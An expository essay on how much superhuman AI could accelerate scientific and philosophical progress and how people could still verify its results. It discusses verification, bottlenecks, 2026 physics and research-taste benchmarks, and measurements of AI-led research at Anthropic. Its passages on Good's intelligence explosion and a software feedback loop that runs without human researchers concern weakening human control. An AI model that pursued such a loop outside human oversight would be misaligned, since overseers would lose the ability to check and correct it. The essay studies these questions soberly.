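# Superhuman AI and the growth of human knowledge and wisdom: how far it could speed them up, and what human oversight would require

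## What faster discovery and human oversight mean

Superhuman AI is AI that outperforms the best human experts at a given task. If such systems could do most scientific work, and perhaps some philosophical work, human knowledge might grow much faster than it ever has. People would then receive answers they could not have found themselves, and sometimes they could not easily tell whether those answers were right. Human oversight of research is whatever keeps people able to decide which answers to accept, build on and act on.

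### Knowledge, understanding and wisdom

Philosophers often start from the idea that knowledge is justified true belief, meaning that a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Analysis of Knowledge*, 2001). The demand for justification excludes lucky guesses. Someone who feels sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. Few philosophers now think the three conditions are enough. Dharmottara, who wrote in India in the eighth century, imagined people looking for water on a hot day who see a mirage, walk to it, and happen to find real water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had a reason for it, but they were right only by luck. Someone who accepts a correct result from an AI system because of a plausible argument that contains a hidden mistake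 is in much the same position.

Knowledge passes easily from one person to another. If a reliable friend says that the next train arrives at 4:15, the listener now knows it too. Philosophers call this testimony. Gelfert (2018) reports in *Testimony* that most philosophers agree people could hardly know as much as they think they do without it.

Understanding requires more than knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) describes it as a grasp of how things connect, which on many accounts includes being able to use that grasp. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen and predict what will happen if she changes a part. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard gives the example of someone who learns from a good source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. That person knows the cause, but will probably keep asking questions until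 they see how the moon's gravity produces the tides.

Philosophers disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Alison Hills argues that understanding is an ability, and that people cannot pass on abilities by talking. Stephen Grimm offers a counterexample in which a colleague arrives late and says "traffic", and the listener understands at once. But the listener already knows about roads and rush hours, and a reader of an AI-written proof full of new concepts may have no such background. People are also poor judges of their own understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil found that many people think they know how a helicopter achieves lift or how pedals move a bicycle, but are badly mistaken. So a scientist's feeling of having followed an AI system's explanation is weak evidence that they understand it. A better test is whether they can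 apply the explanation to a new case.

Wisdom is good judgment about which ends to pursue and how to avoid large mistakes. Philosophers disagree about the details but broadly agree that it has to do with living well, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026). Robert Nozick wrote that a wise person knows, among other things, the most important goals, how to reach them without sacrificing too much, the dangers on the way, and the unavoidable limits. Aristotle thought that a person could have a great deal of knowledge and lack wisdom. He said that Thales and Anaxagoras knew things that were "remarkable, admirable, difficult, and divine, but useless", because they did not seek human goods. Some contemporary philosophers, including Sharon Ryan, hold that a wise person must still know something of academic subjects.

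A new drug can illustrate all three. Suppose an AI system proposes a compound for a deadly infection, and a large randomised trial finds that the compound halves deaths, though nobody can say why.

- Doctors *know* that the drug works, and their patients can know it on the doctors' word.
- Nobody *understands* the drug yet. Doctors cannot predict whether it will work in children, whom the trial left out, or what to try if the infection becomes resistant. Biochemists who work out the mechanism may be able to.
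- If the factory can supply only one patient in ten, somebody must decide who gets it: the sickest, the youngest, the nurses, or whoever pays most. That decision calls for *wisdom*, and neither the trial nor the mechanism settles it.

After the trial, the drug's effect is a verified finding, meaning that someone has checked the result and found it correct, even if no person can explain why it holds. It becomes an understood finding when people can also explain, defend and contest it. AI could produce many verified findings that never become understood ones. Some philosophers would find that unsatisfactory, since they think understanding is worth more than knowledge.

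### Producing an answer and checking it

Checking a claimed result means finding out whether it is correct, by any method the field accepts. This can take far less work than producing the result. For example, someone trying to write 8,051 as a product of two smaller whole numbers could test the primes in order. The first 22 primes would fail before 83 gave the answer, 83 × 97. Anyone who is given that answer can check it with one multiplication.

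The gap between finding factors and checking them widens quickly as the numbers grow. If a number has two prime factors of 150 digits each, multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes about 150 × 150 = 22,500 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant. Finding them by trying every possible divisor could take around 10¹⁵⁰ attempts. Mathematicians have much better methods, but on ordinary computers the time that the known methods take still rises far faster than the time needed for multiplying. The checker also doesn't need to trust whoever found the factors or know how they did it.

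Other tasks are also hard to do but easy to check. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku and the code for a website like Instagram as examples. A team of engineers takes years to write that code, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. The website fits slightly less well than sudoku, because a visitor clicking around would miss a security hole or a fault that appears once in a million uses.

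To check the claim that eating meat is morally wrong, a person has to read the argument for it, try the premises on other cases, and look for objections and weigh them. This is more or less the work that went into producing the argument. Two careful people can do all this and reach opposite conclusions, and no calculation or later measurement will show which of them made the mistake.

Taking the answer on trust is awkward too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* divide philosophers into pessimists, who see something wrong with relying on another person's word in moral matters, and optimists, who think it no worse than doing so elsewhere. One explanation for the pessimists' unease is that people want moral understanding, which a bare verdict does not give them. Hills points out that someone could accept on hearsay that it is right to give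 to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim idea of how that reason supports the conclusion.

Most fields lie somewhere between the factored number and the moral claim. A rough ordering, from the easiest to check to the hardest, looks like this:

| Field | How people usually check a result | What can remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematics | A program goes through every step of a formal proof, which is a proof in a computer language | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician meant |
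| Software | Tests and ordinary use | Rare faults, security holes, needs that nobody wrote a test for |
| Experimental science | New measurements and repeated experiments | Other explanations of the same data; slow or rare effects |
| History and policy | Documents, comparisons between cases, later outcomes | What would have happened otherwise |
| Ethics | Arguments, objections, judgments about cases | Whether the view that survives is correct |

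A field's place can change. Mathematics sits at the top only when a proof is in a form that a program can check. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture but could not vouch for it, and a machine had to check it later. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), who describe this case in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, distinguish checks by machine, judgment by AI agents and judgment by people. They want researchers to rely on machine checks as much as possible. That can work outside mathematics. Researchers have already put the Langmuir theory of how gases bind to surfaces into a language that a proof checker can read. The checker can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but only laboratory experiments can show whether the assumptions hold for a real gas.

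Many practical questions also span several rows. In the drug example, a statistician can recompute the trial's figures in an afternoon, another hospital would need months or years to repeat the trial, and the question of who should get the first doses belongs at the bottom of the table. A report that an AI system's answer on the drug had passed its checks would mean little unless it specified which part had passed.

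The ordering also bears on where AI is likely to be strong. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Willison (2025) quotes, argues that the best predictor of what AI can learn to do is now whether someone can verify the result. To improve by practice, a system must be able to start again, make many attempts and receive a score for each. This is possible in mathematics and software, but mostly not in ethics, except with a score that stands in for somebody's opinion. If Karpathy is right, AI will tend to be weakest where people are also least able to notice its errors. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to others, but this tendency is a reason not to infer good moral judgment from good proofs.

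### Superhuman at what?

An AI system can be superhuman at one task without being superhuman at others. Haggstrom (2014) noted in *Superintelligence odds and ends V* that chess programs had played clearly better than the best human players for more than a decade. Those programs could not do anything else. A system may be superhuman at finding proofs but mediocre at explaining them or at deciding which theorems are worth proving, so each of these abilities needs its own test.

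By the end of 2026 AI systems take part in nearly every stage of research. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, sorts them into four kinds:

- specialised tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins;
- assistants that search the literature, analyse data or write code on request;
- agents that break a large goal into steps and carry them out, often in teams;
- systems that join AI to laboratory robots and run physical experiments.

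Jedlička writes that with the more autonomous systems, a scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. Gusev and Bernal Neira tried something close to this by giving groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic or a whole field, and access to papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, paper drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that a full review would take them months.

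The largest efforts have gone much further. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Translating the proof into Lean, the proof language and checker behind most AI-written formal proofs in 2026, and checking it there took another 17 hours. Later that month, mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report, including whether the Lean statement matches the claim in words.

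Ordinary users of AI notice the same shift on a smaller scale. In a survey of 637 American and British scientists that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. By their own account, most of them still save time overall.

### Where the hope came from

Speaking at IBM, the British statistician I. J. Good predicted in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines once a machine could design a better one. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the better-known version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better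 machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

Good starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, which is a much stronger assumption than superhuman performance at a single task. His argument doesn't establish how fast progress would be, since each round of design might take a week or ten years, depending on how much building and testing it needs. Good thought that human survival depended on making such a machine early, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But people would have to check the machine's advice on how to control it, and they would by definition be worse than the machine at every kind of thinking involved.

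The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the hope to philosophy in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Haggstrom quotes at length. Bostrom begins by arguing that a discoverer's contribution is to make a result available sooner, since somebody would probably have found it anyway. If a result brings a benefit of *v* a year once people have it, and a researcher's work brings it forward by *t* years, the work is worth roughly *v* × *t*. A cure has a large *v* from the first day, but a delay of some decades in answering an old question about the fundamental nature of reality may do very little harm.

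Bostrom adds that superintelligence, or even moderately enhanced human intelligence, would be better than present thinkers at answering fundamental questions in science and philosophy. It might therefore make sense to leave some of the "eternal questions" to "our hopefully more competent successors", while people work on making sure that there are such successors. In a footnote, he says he does not want everyone to stop doing pure mathematics or philosophy, and suggests only that some of the best minds might move to problems where an earlier answer matters.

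Haggstrom found this wise on the whole, but noticed an oddity in how it values discoveries. Two groups announced proofs of Parisi's conjecture on the same day. Without either group, the other would still have announced its proof that day, so neither brought the result forward. Each group's work therefore counts as worthless, though the two together were plainly worth something. A commenter on the post raised a more practical objection. Google's early search engine relied on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which was then about a century old. Finding the theorem fifty years later would have made no difference, but finding it two hundred years later would have, and nobody at the time could have known which results would become urgent.

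That objection weakens the case for postponing mathematics more than the case for postponing metaphysics, which has few practical uses. Postponement is harder to defend for questions that people must answer before they build the successors, such as what aims to give them. Bostrom accepts that some philosophy is urgent in this way. His proposal also requires people to be able to recognise good answers from the successors, and philosophical answers are among the hardest to check.

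Anyone who wants to hand part of the search for knowledge to AI has to ask how much it could speed up science and philosophy. They also have to ask what people must be able to do to check the results. A factored number can be checked with one multiplication, but it is still unclear what checking a rule about who gets a scarce drug would require.

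## How AI could speed up science, and what would slow it

AI could speed up science by adding a vast amount of thinking to that of human researchers. The speedup would depend on how fast the amount of AI thinking grows, how quickly good ideas get harder to find, and how much of research is work other than thinking.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as the last hundred years did. To illustrate this pace, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a single decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon by the middle of 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer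 Khrushchev's ultimatum.

The argument starts from research effort, meaning the amount of useful thinking that goes into research. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure an AI system's effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could contribute as much. They put the growth of human research effort at about 4% a year. For AI they combine several trends:

- Developers use about 4.5 times as much computation each year to train their largest models.
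- Better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third each year. Together with the larger training runs, this is like having more than ten times as much computation every year.
- The cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04.
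- The computing power available for running finished models grows about 2.5 times a year.

If each copy needs a tenth as much computing power as it did a year earlier, and developers have 2.5 times as much computing power in total, they can run 2.5 × 10 = 25 times as many copies as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat 25 as a low estimate, because developers could also use the gains to run smarter models, and techniques applied after training might add another factor of three.

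They describe AI effort as growing about 600 times faster than human effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. The gap is smaller, though still enormous, when measured by doubling time, since on these figures AI effort doubles about every eleven weeks and human effort about every eighteen years.

Fast growth makes little difference while AI's share of research is tiny. The argument therefore depends on AI reaching parity, the point at which AI systems together can do about as much research thinking as all human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that within two decades, and think it could come well within one. After parity, total research effort grows roughly as fast as AI effort does. They sketch two versions of the following decade:

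| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computation for training | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. Even the conservative scenario gives more than ten thousand times that.

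The aggressive scenario relies on a software feedback loop, a version of Good's intelligence explosion that needs only better software. The loop keeps going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation manages only a 1.5-fold improvement, progress slows almost immediately. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the chance of an accelerating loop is roughly even. Their conservative scenario doesn't assume one, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on it.

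It does assume parity, and it assumes that trends will continue, which nobody can guarantee. The trends had not slowed after the period MacAskill and Moorhouse drew on. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many AI tests rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. But test scores are a poor measure of research effort, because a system can do very well on exam questions and still contribute little to a project that lasts for months.

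### When ideas get harder to find

MacAskill and Moorhouse get their 600-fold requirement from a standard equation in the economics of growth. In one common form it reads:

new ideas per year = δ × S^λ × A^φ

- *S* is research effort.
- *A* is the existing stock of ideas, which economists usually infer from how productive technology has become.
- λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1 that allows for wasted effort when more people work side by side. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the output of ideas. If λ is ½, doubling the effort multiplies output by only about 1.4. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.
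- φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. Above 0, they help, as the microscope helped biology. Below 0, they hinder, because people have already taken the easy discoveries.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the scale.

Economists usually measure progress as a percentage, so they divide both sides by *A*. The yearly growth rate of ideas is then δ × S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ). If φ is 1, a research community of constant size can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If φ is less than 1, the divisor grows with knowledge, so the community's percentage growth falls each year, which is called the "fishing out" effect. Recent history seems to fit this pattern. Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov (2025), in *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing*, cite evidence that ideas are becoming harder to find and that research productivity has fallen across most fields.

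To estimate roughly how much fishing out matters, suppose that 4% annual growth in research effort has been just enough to keep progress steady. Over a century, that growth multiplies effort by 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50, so after a century's worth of discoveries, researchers need about 50 times as much effort to keep up the old pace. Fitting those discoveries into a decade also means working ten times as fast. If λ is 1, that takes ten times today's effort at the start of the decade and about 500 times (10 × 50) by the end. Without fishing out, ten times would be enough throughout.

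If λ is ½, working ten times as fast takes a hundred times the effort, so the effort required at the end of the decade rises to 100 × 50 = 5,000 times, still far less than ten million. Even if ideas get harder to find, that alone doesn't make the forecast fail, as long as AI effort keeps multiplying.

They count more heavily against a more modest hope, that AI will give science a single large boost. Suppose research effort jumps tenfold and then goes back to growing 4% a year. With λ at 1, progress is ten times as fast as before at first, but only about two and a half times as fast after ten years. The decade brings about 45 years' worth of progress, and the speedup keeps shrinking after that.

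The equation also treats all research effort as interchangeable, as if a million more AI theorists could make up for a missing laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for the equipment, materials and time that research needs by raising the required growth in effort another tenfold, to about 10,000-fold, which is still within their conservative scenario. But a fixed allowance assumes that enough extra thinking can always replace missing experiments, and it can't when a question can only be settled by a measurement that nobody has made.

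### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes at the problem from the laboratory side. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force. Hiring more pilots is no use when there are no more planes. He names five things that can run short or get in the way when intelligence is plentiful:

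- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Even a very powerful AI could forecast the paths of three bodies orbiting one another only slightly further ahead than people can now.
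- People impose constraints, including laws on clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei still expects a large speed-up in biology. He imagines millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can direct laboratory work. He guesses that these copies would bring the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

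Amodei predicts about the same tenfold speed-up as MacAskill and Moorhouse, but for different reasons. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, cheap genome sequencing or better microscopes. He believes such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

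This evidence is suggestive at best. People who make several major discoveries often have better laboratories and more money as well as more skill. It is also easier to see that a discovery was within reach once someone has made it. The CRISPR case supports a narrower claim, that progress sometimes depends on someone connecting facts already in print. An AI system that had read all the biology literature might be very good at making such connections.

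Amodei is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year because too many animal experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. He is less worried about clinical trials. He argues that much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work, because a small benefit takes a large trial to detect. Regulators approved the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines in nine months. A drug against ageing would be harder to test quickly because its effects might take decades to appear.

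### What a bottleneck does to the total

Amodei's limits lend themselves to a simple calculation. Call the share of a research project's time that nobody can speed up *s*. AI makes the rest run *k* times faster. A project that once took one unit of time now takes s + (1 − s)/k, so the whole project runs

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

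In a ten-year project, researchers might spend two years waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond, and eight years thinking, reading, planning and writing. The share of the time that AI can't shorten, *s*, is then 0.2. If AI does the eight years' work a hundred times faster, that work takes 29 days. The two years of waiting remain, so the project runs only about 4.8 times faster.

| Share that stays slow (*s*) | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
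|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Research can become ten times faster only if *s*, the share of research time that AI doesn't speed up, is below 10%, however fast the AI is. If AI makes the rest a hundred times faster, *s* can be at most about 9%. Once the thinking is fast, a laboratory gains more from shortening an experiment than from buying a better model.

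Checking is also part of *s* wherever people insist on doing it themselves. If people spend 5% of the original project time reading and testing the results, the project can never run more than twenty times faster. The share of time spent checking can rise as AI produces more. Gusev and Bernal Neira's coding agents took weeks to write papers and proofs that the researchers expected to spend months reviewing.

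Small disagreements about *s* can produce large disagreements about how much more productive researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it had observed from its model, which was reported as fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. It estimates that a gain of about fivefold would be enough, and argues that fortyfold would do much more than double progress. In the simple formula, a fivefold gain doubles progress if *s* is about 38%, and a fortyfold gain does so if *s* is about 49%. Neither side used exactly this formula, but it shows how people who roughly agree about what slows research could differ eightfold on the gain needed.

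Optimists reply in several ways, mostly by arguing that *s* is not fixed. One reply is that experiments can run in parallel. Testing twenty compounds one after another, at three months each, takes five years. Testing them all at once takes three months but needs twenty times as much laboratory space. This doesn't work when the choice of the second compound depends on the result of the first. Amodei accepts that some such chains cannot be shortened, but thinks that most major discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so many chains can run side by side. The formula would still limit how much each project speeds up, but far more projects would finish each year.

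Simulations can replace some physical experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse say this may work in biochemistry, materials science and robotics, and that AI could also reanalyze existing data. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge built into it, and researchers know least in the areas where they are looking for something new.

Researchers could also choose their experiments better. If laboratory time is scarce and thinking is plentiful, it makes sense to put what would have been thousands of years of human thought into planning one experiment. In the ten-year project, a plan that needed half as many experiments in sequence would cut *s* from 20% to 10% of the original time. The waiting would then take one year instead of two, and if the eight years of other work still shrank to 29 days, the project would run about 9.3 times faster.

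MacAskill and Moorhouse also reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so a century's worth could come mostly from mathematics, computer science and other fields that need few experiments, even if medicine stood still. This may be right as economics, but the forecast then doesn't imply a century of progress in every field. Somebody waiting for an Alzheimer's treatment would gain little from a century of progress mostly in computer science.

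### What researchers measured in 2026

Most of these arguments date from before AI systems could do much research on their own. In 2026, researchers began to measure some of the abilities involved. Theoretical physics is a good place to look for a large speed-up because theorists need little equipment. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, February 2025) found that AI models could not solve most of its research-level problems.

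*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. In one problem, the solver must adapt a published calculation about a kind of black hole from five dimensions to four, then solve the resulting equations numerically. This took an author of the original paper about a day. The problems have numerical answers that are hard to guess, so they can be checked against an answer key.

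The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra working as an agent with tools and web access, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of about $2.30 a problem. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46. Without web access both got 46, which suggests they had memorised much of the physics literature. Weaker systems made mistakes an expert would have noticed. Two used the five-dimensional formulas without changing them.

At first the graders thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they looked again and consulted the experts who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions, and in every such case Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. A disagreement between an AI system and a human answer key is therefore no longer good evidence that the AI is wrong, at least for calculations like these. Comparing answers with a key also misses any error that the AI and the expert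 share, as could happen if both relied on the same mistaken formula from a published paper.

Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once on each track, and some of the experts had used AI to help solve their problems, so the exact scores deserve some caution. The larger limit is that every problem involves applying known techniques to a question somebody has already made precise. Before that, somebody has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In the researchers' experience, AI agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when they get stuck, and the problems they propose tend to focus on dull details. Agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, although they had solved important open problems in mathematics. If calculation takes up half of a theorist's time, making it instant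 would only double the theorist's pace.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from the same month, reports lower scores. It gave five models 63 problems about deriving published results and 43 about what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The models solved between 49% and 68% of the first set and, without outside material, between 19% and 74% of the second. Even with tools, they made conceptual errors and left out arguments. *PHYRD* graded the steps as well as the results, which may partly explain the lower scores, since a final number can be right when the argument for it has gaps.

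Choosing experiments is harder to measure than solving set problems, and it bears more directly on the bottleneck. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. The system being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code so that programming skill would not affect the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same computing time and coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

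Opus 5.5 reached comparable results with 2.3 times less experimental computation than that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Among the leading models, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the same gain applied to the waiting time in the ten-year project above, *s* would fall from 20% to about 9%, and the project would run about ten times faster instead of 4.8 times.

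There is little reason to expect such a gain in a biology laboratory yet. Scoring a result in TasteVal usually takes less than ten minutes, and the goal is clear from the start. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. The quality of the models' final results has also improved much more slowly than their efficiency, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

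Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the submitted solutions for new ideas. They had an AI model label 540 of them, and none contained a component that was absent from the published literature. Nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts did no better. Most of their solutions combined known methods, and a few modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anybody to invent a method, so the test is weak evidence about whether AI could.

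Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an economic model of AI research and found that the software feedback loop could sustain itself over most of the plausible range, provided that AI directed every experiment and companies spent nothing on human researchers. Human involvement would slow the loop. If a third of the spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget.

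Anthropic has tried to measure how far its own research has moved in that direction, and published the figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Its model Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's role on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

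By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work with full autonomy. Claude models also produced the ratings, which is a reason to want an outside check. The share of work Claude led is also not a measure of how much it sped up research. If that 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone on as before, research would have run only about 1.35 times as fast.

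METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to examine internal data and interview about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate drops to 1.4 times as fast when the analysis includes other companies' models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that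 would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

AI research is an unusually favourable case because its experiments run on computers, its results come with scores, and the people doing it build the tools themselves. The evidence for science as a whole is broader but weaker. Bianchini and colleagues studied more than five million AI-related publications from 2000 to 2024, across 27 fields. They estimate that a paper using both AI and supercomputers had about a 16% chance of introducing a term that later researchers took up, compared with about 5% for a paper using neither. They note that this is only a correlation, since the best scientists and richest institutions may adopt new tools first. Their data also end before agents could do a theorist's calculations for a few dollars, and new terms in papers are a very indirect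 measure of how fast knowledge grows.

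## Whether AI could speed up philosophy and wisdom

Philosophers don't need laboratories, so the physical delays that slow biology hardly affect them. In the bottleneck formula, *s*, the share of the work that AI can't shorten, could be close to zero for philosophy. If AI systems were good at philosophy, they could speed it up more than almost any experimental science. People disagree about whether they will be good at it, largely because philosophical answers are so hard to score in training. Wisdom may be harder to speed up, because much of it seems to come from long experience.

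### Better tools for human philosophers

In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros argue that AI could add about as much to philosophy as losing every book, article and notebook would take away. They compare AI with the invention of writing and ask readers to imagine an accident that destroys all these texts. Philosophers would have to rely on memory and conversation, and would lose touch with thinkers from other times and places.

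They have in mind tools that people use, and leave aside AI systems that do philosophy on their own. They describe six kinds:

- *Recommendation* tools suggest papers, objections and questions that bear on a draft.
- *Synthesis* tools summarise existing work and keep encyclopedias up to date.
- *Systematizing* tools trace how positions support or undermine one another, as when a view about language favours a particular view about ethics.
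- *Simulation* tools answer as a Platonist or the philosopher Philippa Foot might.
- *Formalizing* tools turn ordinary sentences into formal logic.
- *Reasoning* tools work out what follows from a large set of claims.

Someone might give a reasoning tool two premises: that there could be a physical duplicate of them that is not conscious, and that if there could, eliminative materialism is false. (Eliminative materialism is the view that ordinary mental states, such as beliefs, do not really exist.) The tool would derive that eliminative materialism is false. It could not establish whether such a duplicate is possible, which is what philosophers argue about, but a materialist could see from the output exactly which premises they might have to give up.

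This becomes more useful as the number of claims grows. Comparing 300 claims two at a time means considering 300 × 299 ÷ 2 = 44,850 pairs. At ten minutes a pair, that would take a philosopher nearly four years of full-time work, but many copies of an AI system could do it in an afternoon. The competition essay *The purpose of philosophical AI will be: To orient ourselves in thinking* recommends starting with jobs like this, because language models do best at moderately complex language tasks and can repeat them thousands of times.

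Philosophy would still be far from instant with AI, because somebody has to read the output. If a tool produced a thousand objections to an argument and a philosopher spent ten minutes on each, sorting them would take about a month of full-time work. That might be worthwhile if it turned up a handful of objections that nobody would otherwise have thought of.

Clay and Ontiveros conclude that philosophy would probably progress significantly more with AI tools than without them. They count as progress both gaining knowledge and taking steps towards it, such as finding mistakes or asking better questions. This broad definition makes their conclusion easier to establish but also weaker, because philosophers could find many more mistakes every year and be no closer to knowing whether it is wrong to eat meat. Writing had a similarly mixed effect. It preserved Plato's questions for later philosophers,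 but they still disagree about many of them.

Some philosophers already rely on AI. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), MacAskill discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy, the tradition that emphasises precise argument. The philosopher Dan Kaufman, who is less impressed, writes in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) that a number of academic philosophers are embracing AI in their research and that many of their colleagues sympathise. These are signs that philosophers are adopting AI, but finding out whether their philosophy is any better would require comparing the resulting papers.

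### Could AI find the answers itself?

Tools would help, but a century of philosophical progress in a decade would probably require AI systems that do philosophy themselves. *Can AI do philosophy?* argues that such systems are a realistic possibility. Its author, who blogs under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog, wrote it as a visiting scholar at Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill and Moorhouse work. Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60% odds" that AI able to answer the major moral questions correctly is possible in principle, and thinks that AI systems that fell short of that would probably still come closer than people do.

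The 60% is the estimated probability that such systems are possible at all, with no date specified, so it gives no reason to expect a speed-up in any particular decade.

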